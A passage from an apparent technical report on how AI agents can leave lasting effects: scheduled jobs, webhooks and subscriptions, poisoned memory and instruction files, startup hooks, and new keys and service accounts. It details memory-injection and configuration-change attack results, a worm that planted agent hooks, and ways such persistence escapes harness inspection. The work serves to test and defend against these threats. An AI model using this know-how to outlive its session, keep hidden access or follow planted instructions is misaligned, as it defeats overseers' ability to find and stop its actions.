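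Agents can often create these jobs themselves. Codex can set up an automation when a user describes one in conversation, and so can an installed skill. OpenClaw's agent offers to schedule a task that the user has requested several times, and creates the job only after the user confirms. Hermes turns off its scheduling tool during scheduled runs so that the agent cannot use it to schedule more runs, but an agent with command-line access might still be able to use the operating system's scheduler.

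Sometimes neither the user nor the agent creates the job. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that connecting a financial account may add a weekly finances task automatically. A harness that compared task lists before and after such a session would find a new recurring task and could wrongly attribute it to the agent.

A returning agent may also stop before it acts. ChatGPT pauses a task when an action needs approval. Anthropic's cloud tasks treat the saved prompt as the run's assignment, but not as the user's consent to particular actions. Most of these runs start in a mode where a second model decides whether to allow actions that would otherwise wait for the user. By default, a new cloud task can use every outside service the user has connected to Claude, and its actions there appear under the user's name. For example, a GitHub commit would show the developer's account whether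 the developer or the returning agent made it.

### Records that are not on the test machine

A developer can create a Claude cloud task from a laptop's command line, but the record is stored in the developer's claude.ai account and the task runs on Anthropic's servers by default, so wiping the laptop doesn't delete the record or stop the task. According to OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks*, ChatGPT tasks work similarly when they need only connected services, but tasks that need local files require the user's computer and the desktop app. A harness that inspects only the test machine will miss every task that runs on a provider's servers.

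Hermes can keep a job's record and its trigger in different places. The job file stays with the agent, but an optional service called Chronos sets a timer on Nous Research's servers for each job's next run. The agent's process can then stop between runs, and the server wakes it when a job is due. An inspector who found no running process could easily conclude that no job would run.

The harness therefore also has to query the product accounts and databases, each of which has gaps. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's Compliance API for enterprise customers includes scheduled tasks, but the data export for personal accounts does not. According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, the standard list shows only enabled jobs, so the harness has to request all jobs to find disabled ones that someone could turn back on later.

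The harness's login method can also determine the result. Claude Code's command for creating cloud tasks requires a claude.ai subscription login and doesn't work with an API key. A harness that signs in with an API key will therefore never record an agent creating a cloud task through that command, but this is weak evidence of what the same agent would do on a subscriber's laptop. With a subscription login, a task created in one test stays in the account and can run during the next, unless the harness deletes it or uses a new account for each test.

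## How do webhooks and event subscriptions bring an agent back?

A job can wait for an event instead of a time. On the web, this is usually done with a *webhook*, in which one service stores an address and sends a message there whenever a chosen kind of event happens. A software team might use one so that GitHub, which hosts code, notifies the team's server when someone proposes a change. Without it, the server would have to keep checking GitHub for changes. A subscriber only needs to express interest once, when creating the webhook, according to GitHub's *About webhooks*. A single request during an agent's session can therefore still have effects months later.

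### From registration to a running agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to arrange an automatic review of every pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). The arrangement works like this:

1. The agent registers a webhook by giving GitHub an address and a choice of events, in this case the opening of a pull request.
2. GitHub stores the subscription with the repository. The agent's session can now end.
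3. A week later, a colleague opens a pull request.
4. GitHub sends an HTTP request, the kind of message browsers send to websites, to the stored address with data about the pull request.
5. A program at that address, called the handler, reads the message and starts a script or a new agent run.

GitHub only delivers the message, so restarting the agent depends on the handler that receives it. If the agent had put that handler in its own container, removing the container would leave a webhook that still sends messages but restarts nothing. Often the agent doesn't need to create a handler, because many companies already run build servers that accept such messages.

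Like the crontab line in the earlier example, the handler needs a working model key to start an agent. It may also need a credential to find out what happened. Google's *Get push notifications* explains that Google Calendar notifications have no message body, so the handler has to make another request to see the change. Gmail notifications contain only the email address and a number marking a point in the mailbox's history, according to Google's *Push Notifications*. A handler that has lost access to the mailbox might still start when a notification arrives, but it could not read the new mail.

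### Where subscriptions are stored

Many systems besides GitHub offer something similar.

| Kind | Example of an event | Where the record sits | What runs |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Repository webhook | Someone opens a pull request | GitHub | Whatever the receiving server starts |
| Continuous-integration workflow | Someone updates a pull request | A file in the repository | A build job, which can include an agent |
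| Mail rule linked to a workflow | A matching email arrives | The mail and workflow services | The workflow's steps |
| Mailbox, calendar or chat subscription | A meeting changes | Google or Microsoft | Whatever the receiving server starts |
| Cloud event rule | Someone uploads a file | The cloud account | A function in the same account |
| WMI subscription | A server's performance drops | The Windows machine | A program on that machine |
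| udev rule | Someone plugs in a device | A file on the Linux machine | A program on that machine |
| Event-triggered automation | Someone posts a Slack message | An account with the agent's vendor | An agent |

Continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests code after each change, can also start an agent. An example workflow in OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* runs the Codex agent whenever someone opens, updates or reopens a pull request. Each run gets its model key from the repository's secrets and its prompt from a file in the repository. Editing that file would change what later runs do, even if the workflow and its trigger stayed the same. Comparing the repository before and after a session would reveal an edit to the prompt file or the workflow, but not necessarily a build trigger created through a web console, a method that Google Cloud's *Automate builds in response to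 webhook events* describes.

Services such as Microsoft's Power Automate can run a series of steps when an email arrives, and one of those steps could call an agent. A mail rule that only moves messages into a folder doesn't start anything. MITRE's *Event Triggered Execution* (2020) includes an analytic that looks for data forwarding or unusual access after an email rule or file upload starts a workflow.

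Cloud providers can also run a function (a small program that needs no server of its own) when an event occurs. MITRE's example is Pacu, a tool for testing the security of Amazon's cloud. Pacu can create functions that run when someone uploads an infrastructure template or creates a user, role or group. Code that starts this way may run under a more powerful account than the one that created the trigger.

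Operating systems had event subscriptions long before agents existed. Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI) lets administrators monitor and manage Windows machines. In an example from Microsoft's *Receiving Events at All Times*, an administrator wants an email when a server's performance declines. Constantly running a program to check would waste resources, so WMI offers a "permanent event consumer", which a filter connects to the relevant events. On Linux, udev manages devices such as keyboards and hard drives. According to MITRE's *Udev Rules*, its rule files pair a hardware event with an action, and changing those in /etc requires root permissions.

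### Event triggers in agent products

Claude's cloud tasks can start from a GitHub event or a request to a web address, with or without a schedule. Anthropic starts a new session for each GitHub event, so two updates to one pull request produce two independent sessions. A user can ask Claude to add a GitHub trigger from the command line, but has to use the website to add a web-address trigger. An agent whose harness gives it only a command line may therefore create GitHub triggers but never web-address triggers.

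The coding tool Cursor accepts a wider range of events, including Slack messages, emoji reactions, error reports and incident alerts. Cursor's *Automations* says users can create an automation from a local agent session by describing it in plain language. The automation restarts an agent and gives it instructions. By default, it also keeps notes that later runs can read. Cursor warns that untrusted input may leave misleading or malicious notes that affect those runs.

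In OpenHands, an automation that responds to GitHub events needs no separate setup, but for a service such as Linear or Stripe, the user must first register a webhook. The automation and the webhook are then separate records, and deleting only the automation could leave the webhook behind.

Anyone who can cause an event that triggers an agent can decide when the agent runs, and may supply some of what it reads. To limit this influence, Anthropic labels any text in a request to a Claude task's address as untrusted and tells Claude not to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt includes an instruction to do so. Cursor refuses to run most pull-request triggers on changes from forks (separate copies of a project) because running outside code with the repository's permissions would be unsafe.

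### How long a subscription lasts

The lifetimes given in official documentation vary widely. The Microsoft 365 rows below come from Microsoft's reference page for Graph, the interface programs use to access the company's online services.

| Subscription | Longest life without renewal |
| :- | :- |
| Microsoft 365: whether a user is online | 1 hour |
| Microsoft 365: Outlook mail, with content included in the notification | 1 day |
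| Microsoft 365: Teams chat messages | 3 days |
| Microsoft 365: Outlook mail, without the content | 7 days |
| Gmail mailbox | 7 days |
| Microsoft 365: OneDrive files | Just under 30 days |
| Google Calendar | The time requested or Google's own limit, whichever is shorter |
| WMI, temporary | Until Windows restarts or WMI stops |
| WMI, permanent | Until someone cancels it |
| GitHub webhook | No renewal needed |

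Microsoft's *Monitoring Events* adds that a permanent WMI consumer starts again whenever WMI or the system restarts, so it survives a reboot on its own. Microsoft's *Receiving Events Securely* confirms that a temporary consumer does not.

If a subscription has to be renewed, its survival is evidence that someone or something is still renewing it. If a subscription to Teams chat messages is still active a week after the session that created it, the three-day limit means it has been renewed or replaced at least twice. A person, an ordinary business application, or a scheduled job that the agent left behind may have done this. A job left by the agent would be a second persistence mechanism, and if someone deletes the subscription without finding the job, the job might recreate it the next time it runs.

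Renewal also requires working credentials. According to Microsoft's *Reduce missing subscriptions and change notifications*, the application needs a valid access token, and renewal may fail if it no longer has permission to read the data. Google requires user authentication to renew a subscription to Google Workspace events. Revoking the agent's credentials may therefore leave a subscription in place for a few days before it lapses, but would not remove a permanent WMI consumer or a crontab line.

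Subscriptions often lapse by accident. In a forum thread titled *Google Calendar stops triggering after a few days*, users of the automation tool Activepieces found that their calendar triggers had stopped because Google's subscription had expired. Suggested fixes included a job that kept refreshing the subscription and a refresh whenever a new event arrived. Refreshing on each event would fail if a calendar went unchanged for longer than the subscription lasts, but it could work indefinitely on a busy mailbox, where each email could start an agent that renews the subscription before doing anything else. A short maximum lifetime is weak protection when the subscription can restart something that has permission to renew it.

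An application cannot extend an existing Google Calendar subscription, so it has to create a new one with a new identifier, and the two may overlap for a while. A harness that compared identifiers before and after the replacement could report one deletion and one unexplained creation even though nothing had changed in practice.

### How well ATT&CK's categories fit

ATT&CK's main entry for these mechanisms is Event Triggered Execution (T1546), which also includes the shell startup files described earlier. It covers Windows, Linux and macOS, as well as online services, office suites and rented cloud infrastructure. WMI subscriptions, udev rules and cloud functions fit it well, because in each case an event makes the affected system run code.

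A repository webhook fits less well because the program that responds to GitHub's message may run on a server that the repository's owner doesn't know about. In that case, nothing unusual runs on the systems the owner monitors. The webhook also may not restart anything. GitHub's list of uses includes notifying a chat channel and logging events for audit, and webhooks of that kind only keep sending information.

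Whether this kind of forwarding counts as persistence depends on who receives the data. If a stranger receives the details of every code change, the webhook works much like continued read-only access, so it seems reasonable to class it as "keeps access open". If the details go to the team's own chat channel, the webhook is an ordinary lasting change. GitHub's record of the webhook doesn't show what the receiver does with the data, so the record would look the same if someone replaced a handler that writes a log with one that starts an agent.

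For connected applications, the closest entry is Cloud Application Integration (T1671), the late addition to ATT&CK described earlier. MITRE's *Cloud Application Integration* (2025) covers creating a new application, adding a legitimate one and taking over an existing connection. It warns that such a connection can also allow data to leave automatically over time. This fits some forwarding arrangements better than T1546 does, though only when an application integration is involved. (The tokens that such applications hold are a matter for the section on keys and accounts.)

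Before a Claude task can respond to events in a repository, someone has to install Anthropic's GitHub app there. The app is a connected application like those in T1671, while the task's trigger is closer to T1546, so one request can involve both entries. Removing the trigger would not uninstall the app.

### Nothing to see until the event

A subscription may leave no running process and produce no network traffic from the test machine between its creation and the first matching event. A scheduled job is also inactive between runs, but an evaluator can read its next run time and wait. When a Claude task has only event triggers, the command line shows its next run time as "none". If the event is rare, such as the creation of an administrator, a harness could monitor the system for weeks and record no activity.

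Some services send a message when a subscription begins. Google Calendar sends a "sync" message, and Gmail sends a notification immediately after a successful subscription request. These messages go to the subscriber's receiving system, which the harness may not control, and they don't show that a later event would start an agent.

Triggering the event deliberately, for example by sending a test email, is more informative, but a harness that sees no new run after five minutes could wrongly conclude that the subscription is dead. Microsoft gives an average delay of less than a minute for OneDrive file notifications, but a maximum of 60 minutes. Anthropic limits how many GitHub events can start tasks each hour and drops the rest.

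As with schedules stored in a vendor's account, the harness depends on what the company holding the record shows and to whom. Cursor's audit log for enterprise customers records changes to automations shared with the team, but not the creation of private ones or changes to them. Team administrators can still view and disable private automations. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Cloud Application Integration* (2025) likewise relies on the provider's records, such as the Microsoft 365 entry for a user's consent to an application.

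Even a complete record may list the wrong actor, as with the GitHub commits that appear under a developer's name. Microsoft stores who created each Graph subscription, but if an application creates one on behalf of a signed-in user, Microsoft lists that user as the creator.

Someone who finds a subscription may not be able to remove it. If a regular user account created a Google Calendar subscription, only that user can stop it, and only through the application that created it. An investigator with that user's login but a different application couldn't stop it.

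Published tests of agents cover little of this. CyberPersistBench includes WMI, udev and COM (a Windows system that starts software components on demand), which account for 13 of its 203 core tasks. None of its 46 families of mechanisms is a webhook or a subscription at an outside service. Agents averaged 19.2% success in the category that combines scheduled and event triggers, compared with 40% or more in categories such as services and startup entries. The paper suggests that delayed or indirect feedback makes mistakes harder for agents to correct. This plausibly applies to webhooks too. But an agent can register a webhook with one documented request and often gets an immediate reply, so the 19.2% figure is a poor basis for predicting how often agents would succeed with webhooks.

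## How do saved memories and edited default prompts shape later sessions?

A saved memory or an edited default prompt takes effect when a later session loads it into the model's input. Unlike a scheduled job or a webhook, it can't start an agent, so a person or a schedule has to start that session. A harness therefore needs to record which files the scaffold reads, when it reads them, and how the model responds. Startup hooks are an exception because they can start processes themselves. They are commands, stored in an agent's configuration, that the scaffold runs when a session begins.

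### From one session's notes to the next session's prompt

Some memories are saved because a user asks, and others because the model decides to save them, as with ChatGPT. Saving can also be one step of a larger task, such as when a user asks an agent to debug a connection and write down its findings. If the memory is an ordinary file, any program with permission to edit it can add an entry without involving the model.

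Once saved, entries from these different origins can look the same. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested OpenClaw and two related agents that keep their memory in plain text files. At startup, OpenClaw reloads those files without checking who wrote each entry, so it treats an entry added by an attacker the same as one it wrote itself.

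Agents often save a summary rather than the original text. When the agents in this study processed an email or a project's README file, they saved notes about it. A harness that searched the memory for the email's exact wording could therefore miss an entry that came from it.

Products differ more in how they return saved text to a prompt. Some scaffolds load the whole memory file at the start of every session. Others keep a larger store, search it for entries related to the current request, and add only the best matches. When the store is a collection of documents, this is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An agent may also open a notes file partway through a task because the notes seem useful. Resuming a saved conversation brings back the earlier messages themselves.

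In each case, the entry ends up in the same input as the user's request. Niu and colleagues compare this to programs sharing an area of a computer's memory with no partition between them. Developers can train a model to give text from documents less authority than text from users, but a saved note may no longer show which document it came from. An instruction the model would have distrusted in an email could seem more trustworthy a week later among the agent's own notes.

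### Stored, retrieved and acted on

A memory entry affects a later session only if three things happen. The agent has to store it, a later session has to retrieve it, and the model has to act on it. If $s$ is the probability of storage, $r$ the probability of retrieval once stored, and $a$ the probability of action once retrieved, the probability of an effect in one later session is

$$P = s \times r \times a$$

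The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document that includes an instruction to send all future invoices to a new address. The agent saves this instruction in its notes with probability 0.5. If it does, a later session about invoices retrieves the note with probability 0.4, and the model then follows it with probability 0.3. The later session therefore sends an invoice to the new address with probability $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.06$.

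If the scaffold loads the entire memory file every time, retrieval is certain and the result rises to 15%, even though the model is no easier to mislead.

The agent only has to store the note once, and every later session is another opportunity for it to take effect. If the sessions were independent, the probability of at least one effect in $n$ sessions would be

$$s\,[1 - (1 - ra)^n]$$

For 20 sessions, this comes to about 46%. It can't exceed 50%, because in half of all cases the agent never saves the note. Sessions are unlikely to be fully independent, since a model that ignores a note once will probably ignore it again. If they were completely dependent, the figure would stay at 6%. The true value would be between 6% and 46%, so a harness that runs only one follow-up session could badly underestimate the effect. Its report should include the number of follow-up sessions.

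The three probabilities must also be measured in the same set-up. Multiplying a storage rate from one study by a compliance rate from another could be misleading, because a model that readily saves instructions may also readily follow them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) combines published results into possible attack paths but does not assume that success rates carry over from one experiment to another.

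Matsuoka also separates a stored rule from the event that activates it. A note might apply only when a particular topic comes up, and someone other than the person who planted the note may raise that topic. A follow-up session that doesn't include the topic will show no effect, even if the scaffold has loaded the note. Researchers have demonstrated the separate steps of such an attack, but Matsuoka found no public case, up to 5 August 2026, in which a planted rule stayed dormant, was activated later and then caused destruction across many agents.

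### Sixty tests of stored state

Niu and colleagues ran 406 attack tasks, 60 of them about stored state. OpenClaw, which runs through the gateway process described earlier, was the reference version. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs the gateway and the agent's tools under separate user accounts, and SeClaw adds defences such as an audit of the agent's memory. Each task ran in a fresh container with fake credentials, marked so that a program could recognise them wherever they appeared.

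| Task type | Tasks | How the stored state changes |
| :- | -: | :- |
| Memory injection | 20 | The agent reads outside content that contains hidden directives and saves notes on it |
| Direct file change | 10 | A skill or earlier tampering adds instructions to the memory file, bypassing the model |
| Secrets saved to memory | 20 | An ordinary request leads the agent to save passwords or keys in its notes |
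| Configuration change | 10 | A skill edits the gateway's settings, for example to turn off approval prompts |

Only the memory-injection tasks tested survival across a restart. In the first conversation, the agent processed the outside content. The researchers then restarted the gateway, which cleared the conversation but left the files on disk. Next, they made a harmless request, such as a configuration review, and checked whether the saved note made the agent show credentials that it would normally mask.

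The attack success rates for all 60 tasks together were:

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 78.3% | 80.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 71.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 40.0% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 18.3% | 31.7% |

On OpenClaw, the rate ranged from 10% to 78% depending on the model, with the same software and tasks. Small differences in the rate mean little because each task counts for 1.7 percentage points. The study used OpenClaw and NemoClaw releases from March 2026, so the rates may not hold for newer models or versions.

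SeClaw's defences had mixed results. The rate was about 10 points lower than on OpenClaw, averaged over the five models. It fell by 47 points with GPT-5.4 but rose by 22 with Claude Opus 4.6. Niu and colleagues attribute Gemini 3.1 Pro's smaller rise to SeClaw's more structured tool calls, whose required fields the model filled with real credential values.

Together, the memory audit and a feature for restoring earlier versions lowered the average success rate in the memory tasks by only about 1 point, so most of the average improvement probably came from the configuration tasks. Six of those ten tasks involved attempts to change settings that SeClaw doesn't have.

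*Towards Secure Agent Skills* proposes checksums or similar monitoring to detect unauthorised edits to memory files, a common recommendation that it describes as practical today. Such monitoring should help when a skill edits the file directly. It would help less in 40 of the 50 memory tasks, where the agent itself saved the entry through its normal route, because a checksum can detect that the file changed but not whether the agent should have saved that text.

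The attack rate also combines storage with action. Each task's score starts at 1 and loses 0.4 if the change persisted and 0.6 if it influenced behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 on NemoClaw had an attack rate of 18.3%, or 11 successful attacks, and an average score of 0.93. If "success" means failing at least one of the two checks, these figures fit only if all 11 changes persisted and none influenced behaviour. For GPT-5.1-Codex on OpenClaw, the same calculation implies that more than half of the 47 successful attacks made changes that both persisted and influenced behaviour. This reading is uncertain because the study also describes every stored-state task as scoring exactly 0 or 1, which doesn't match its averages. If all 11 attacks had scored 0, the Claude average would have been 0.82. A harness can avoid the ambiguity by reporting storage, retrieval and action separately.

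These tests measure how well agents resist or avoid a harmful change. In 40 tasks, the change came from outside content, a skill or earlier tampering. The other 20 had no attacker, and the agent saved secrets while doing what the user had asked. None of the 60 tested whether an agent would leave instructions for a later session on its own initiative.

The total also leaves out 20 related tasks, which the study counts as attacks through skills. In these, a malicious skill gets the agent to record a lasting "preference". In one case, a supposed security scanner included an instruction to copy a project's credentials into the agent's memory to save time later. After a restart, the agent displayed the credentials in response to a harmless request to verify the settings.

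### Default prompts, instruction files and skills

An agent's configuration can influence later sessions much as its memory does, but it usually affects more of them. A saved note about invoices may matter only when someone mentions invoices, while a default prompt, also called a system prompt, is part of every session that uses it.

| Record | When it takes effect | Does the model have to act on it? |
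| :- | :- | :- |
| Default prompt | In every session that uses it | Yes |
| Instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | Usually when a session starts | Yes |
| Skill's name and description | In every session while the skill is installed | Yes |
| Skill's full instructions | When the model considers the skill relevant | Yes |
| Tool description | While the tool is connected | Yes |
| Permission setting | When the agent tries to do something the setting covers | No, the scaffold applies it |
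| Startup hook | When a session starts | No, the scaffold runs it |

Instruction files contain standing guidance, such as how to run a project's tests. Scaffolds may read them from the user's profile, where they apply to every project, or from a project's directory. If an agent changes an instruction file in a shared repository, the change can affect every colleague whose agent later opens the project.

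*Towards Secure Agent Skills* explains that skills load in stages. At startup, the scaffold puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. If the model selects a skill as relevant, it reads the full instructions, and it opens supporting files only when it needs them. When a skill runs a script, the model normally sees only the script's output.

A skill's short description can therefore influence sessions in which the agent never uses the skill. A reviewer who reads the full instructions carefully but skims the description may miss the part that affects the most sessions. Tool descriptions have a similar effect. MITRE ATLAS (2026), the catalogue of attacks on AI systems, warns that when two tools' descriptions are in the same prompt, one can change how an agent uses the other tool, even if the agent never calls the first.

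A user's approval of a skill normally still applies after the skill's contents change. If an agent or an outsider edits an approved skill, later sessions can load the new version without asking the user again. Such an edit doesn't change the list of installed skills, so a harness also has to compare the files inside each skill.

Even that comparison can miss changes, because some skills tell the agent to read further instructions from a web page, and whoever controls the page can rewrite it without touching the skill. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security used this method to gain control of more than 26,000 agents. The skill they distributed contained nothing malicious, and they put the harmful instructions on the linked page after the skill passed review. They also scanned 142,836 published skills and found that about one in eight relied on untrusted outside instructions. A harness should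 treat such a link as part of the skill and save a copy of the page along with the skill's files.

The analysis of skills divides persistence into two scenarios: memory-file poisoning, the route through instruction files described earlier, and configuration injection, in which a skill changes the agent's settings. The analysis reviews public evidence and includes no new experiment. Of the seven incidents it examines, one involved configuration injection, through a pair of vulnerabilities in Claude Code, and none involved memory-file poisoning. Its evidence for memory-file poisoning comes from a security company's warning and earlier research into retrieval-based agents.

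### Settings and startup hooks

**Permission settings** determine what the model can do without asking, not what it is told to do, so they fit best under "keeps access open". In the configuration tasks of Niu and colleagues, some changes allowed the agent to run commands without asking the user. Others removed the gateway's login requirement or made it reachable from the internet. A change like this can make another persistence mechanism more dangerous. For example, a stored instruction to delete old files might have led only to an approval prompt before the change, but afterwards the agent could delete the files without asking.

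The scaffold might not enforce the written setting. For example, a skill can list the tools it is allowed to use, but the skills standard doesn't require scaffolds to enforce the list. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Claude Code takes the list into account when authorising tool use, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ignores it. A harness therefore has to test permissions in the scaffold people will use.

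**Startup hooks** are common and often useful. A team might use one to load project information or check that the right software is installed. They resemble the operating system's startup files, but they run when a new agent session starts rather than at boot or login.

The scaffold runs the hook itself, so the model doesn't decide whether the command runs. The earlier formula therefore no longer needs the probability that the model acts on the entry. The remaining factors are whether the scaffold loads the setting, whether it asks the user for approval first, and whether the command works.

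In a related test, Niu and colleagues installed skills containing code modules that the gateway loads into its own process and runs at startup. The attack succeeded in all 20 tasks with all five models on OpenClaw and NemoClaw. The code ran before the model received any input, so the attack worked even with Claude Opus 4.6, which had resisted most of the stored-state attacks on those platforms. The attack always failed on SeClaw, because SeClaw doesn't load such modules.

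In February 2026, the security company Check Point Research disclosed the two Claude Code vulnerabilities mentioned above. One let a malicious repository run a hook as soon as Claude Code started, before the user could say whether they trusted the project. The other let a project's settings redirect Claude Code's requests, along with the user's authentication tokens, to an attacker's server. Later versions fixed both. Presumably neither fix would help a user who had already trusted a project if their copy later acquired a malicious hook.

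### A worm that wrote startup hooks

This happened on a large scale in May 2026. A worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself) called Mini Shai-Hulud infected npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* reports that it compromised more than 170 packages from 11 May and links it to the group TeamPCP. The worm stole credentials from developers' machines and left hooks that would run it again.

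The security companies Socket and StepSecurity analysed the code. According to VentureBeat, which reported their findings, the worm wrote to the configuration folders of Claude Code and the code editor VS Code. The sequence went roughly like this:

1. A developer, or an agent working for one, installs a compromised package.
2. The worm collects credentials and adds two files to every repository it can access, one for Claude Code and one for VS Code.
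3. The developer discovers the problem and removes the package, but the two files remain.
4. Someone later opens one of those repositories in Claude Code, and the session-start hook runs the malicious program again. The VS Code file does the same when someone opens the folder there.

Armor considers the third step the main difference from earlier attacks of this kind, in which removing the package also removed the threat. Expel points out that the hooks also survive a reboot. But they don't run on a schedule, so the worm will not run from a repository that nobody opens again.

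A separate wave followed on 19 May and, according to Armor, affected 317 packages within 22 minutes. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* traces it to a compromised maintainer account. It reports that when Claude Code opened an affected project, the hook started a program that searched more than 130 file locations and 80 environment variables for credentials, and nothing appeared in the terminal. Sonar calls Mini Shai-Hulud the first real supply-chain attack designed to persist through the sessions of coding agents.

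Armor describes a settings file inside each repository, whereas Expel tells users to check the settings file in their home directory. A harness should include both places in its snapshots, because a hook in the home directory could affect every project, and a hook in a repository could spread to anyone who downloads a copy.

The worm shows that outsiders consider agent configuration a worthwhile place to persist. It is not evidence that agents choose to put hooks there, because the malicious program wrote the files itself, without relying on a model. Suppose a user asks an agent to install a package during a test, and a new hook appears. A snapshot comparison would show the hook but not whether the agent or the package created it, so the harness needs to record which process wrote the file and what started that process.

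### The entries in ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS has three main entries for these changes. The dates and maturity levels below come from version 2026.07, whose most recent entries date from 31 July 2026.

| Entry | Added | Maturity | What it covers |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | 30 September 2025 | Demonstrated | Harmful text in an agent's saved memory or in a conversation thread |
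| Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | 30 September 2025 | Demonstrated | Changes to default prompts, knowledge sources, tool settings or security controls |
| AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) | 30 March 2026 | Realized | Harmful content in a tool's description, code or responses |

Context Poisoning and Modify AI Agent Configuration were among 14 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE developed with the security company Zenity. The Memory variant of Context Poisoning (AML.T0080.000) can affect any future conversation that uses the memory. The Thread variant (AML.T0080.001) lasts only as long as its thread, although a thread can continue over several sessions and include several people. In a group chat, one person's message can influence how the agent later responds to everyone else.

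On 31 July 2026, MITRE added the first variants of Tool Poisoning, with separate ones for a tool's description, its code and its responses. Poisoned code can do harm without the model following any instruction. For example, an email tool could send the requested message and secretly copy it to someone else. A harmless tool that faithfully returns a malicious web page falls under other ATLAS entries, not Tool Poisoning. An older entry, RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070), covers harmful documents in a collection that an agent searches.

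MITRE gives a technique the maturity level "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise or system, and "Realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Version 2026.07 still lists Modify AI Agent Configuration as "Demonstrated" more than two months after the Mini Shai-Hulud worm appeared, although the worm's changes to Claude Code's settings would seem to make the technique "Realized". MITRE may not have reviewed the incident yet, or may regard the worm as ordinary malware. A maturity level is therefore a cautious minimum, and a harness shouldn't use it to dismiss changes as too theoretical to check.

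Some changes could fit more than one label. An edit to CLAUDE.md could count as a changed configuration, because the file contains standing instructions, or as poisoned memory, because some agents save notes in such files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* calls such an edit memory-file poisoning. A harness that records which file changed and when the scaffold reads it can apply either label later.

The wording of entries also changes. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* has a shorter, apparently earlier description of the technique, which begins with the claim that attackers "may achieve persistence" this way. The ATLAS description now begins with how attackers alter a tool and mentions persistent influence only later, as something the tool may provide once an agent can use it.

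MITRE's catalogue of defences, D3FEND, connects attack techniques to artifacts, which are the files, processes and other digital objects that an attack touches. It has no artifacts yet for tool poisoning, *AI Agent Context Poisoning* or *Modify AI Agent Configuration*. A harness developer can look up which event to record for a new scheduled task on Windows, but to record a changed memory or default prompt, the developer first has to work out where each scaffold stores it.

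## How do new keys and accounts keep access open?

A key needs no schedule, no running process, and no scaffold to load it. It can sit in a text file for a year and still give access to anyone who presents it, whether that is the agent that created it, a later agent, the user, or a stranger who found the file. The key does nothing until someone uses it, so that use is its trigger.

Matsuoka counts authority as a separate ingredient of an attack, alongside the stored rule and the event that activates it. In an invented example, a company's agents share a skill or memory record that contains a dormant rule, and a later email activates it. Agents that can only draft text may pass the rule on, while those with cloud or repository credentials can carry it out. Giving an agent a new key can therefore make a stored rule dangerous, even if the rule itself has not changed.

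### Accounts, credentials and permissions

An account is an identity that a system recognises, and a *service account* is one intended for a program. A credential, such as a key or a token, proves that its holder may act as that account. A role assignment determines what the account may do.

| Record | Who creates it | How long it usually lasts | What ends it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| API key | A service, when an account holder asks for one | Until someone deletes it, unless it has an expiry date | Deleting the key or disabling its account |
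| Access token | A login service, after checking another credential | Minutes to hours | Expiry; some services can cancel it early |
| Refresh token, which obtains new access tokens | The same login service | Days, or indefinitely | Withdrawing the authorization behind it; at some services, a password change |
| SSH key, for logging in to a server | The user generates a pair; the server lists the public half | Until someone removes it | Removing the public half from every server that lists it |
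| Service account | Anyone with permission to create accounts | Until someone deletes it | Disabling or deleting it |
| Role assignment | Anyone with permission to grant roles | Until someone removes it, unless it has an end date | Removing it |
| Signing key, which a service uses to issue tokens | The service's operator | Until the operator replaces it | Making every system that trusts the key reject it |

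Short-lived tokens usually come from a longer-lived credential. A GitHub App, for example, is an integration with its own identity, permissions and private key. tommeier's *GitHub App Token Buildkite Plugin* describes how a program signs a short statement with that key and exchanges it for an installation token, which works for one hour. When the token expires, the program can repeat the exchange.

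The one-hour limit restricts someone who has copied only the token, but it hardly affects someone who has the private key. If an administrator revokes that key at time $t$ and tokens last for $L$, the last token may work until $t + L$ unless the service also cancels tokens it has already issued. For a 24-hour token, that could mean almost another day of access.

Some build systems now use these tokens to avoid storing permanent keys. Buildkite's *Check out GitHub code without long-lived credentials on self-hosted agents* describes a token for build machines that can only read one repository and expires an hour after GitHub issues it. ("Agents" here means build programs.) Buildkite warns that the Git settings for this feature, which direct Git to a helper that supplies a login, stay on existing machines after jobs finish. A harness could find these settings after a job, but they don't contain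 a lasting credential.

Personal access tokens, which act for a person's GitHub account, can last forever, according to tommeier. In October, GitHub (2026) announced changes to help developers move away from the older kind of token, including a way for GitHub Apps to return gradually to short-lived tokens.

### A one-hour token and a permanent key

Suppose a developer asks an agent to set up nightly backups of a cloud database. The agent has its own identity in the company's cloud, and at 10:00 it receives a token that lasts one hour. By 10:20 it has created a service account called "backup-writer", given it a role that can read the database, and made it a key with no expiry date. This is fairly ordinary, since the backup program needs a way to log in.

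| Later event | The agent's own access | The key for backup-writer |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The token expires at 11:00 | Ends, unless the agent gets another token | Works |
| The developer changes their password | No change | Works |
| An administrator deletes the agent's identity | The agent can't get another token | Works |
| An administrator removes backup-writer's role | No change | Can still log in, but can't read the database |
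| An administrator deletes the key | No change | Stops working, but backup-writer can receive a new key |
| An administrator deletes backup-writer | No change | Stops working |

The first three events don't affect the key because the cloud service checks whether the backup-writer account exists and what it may do, but normally not whether the account's creator still exists. The audit log may name the creator, but that entry doesn't affect access.

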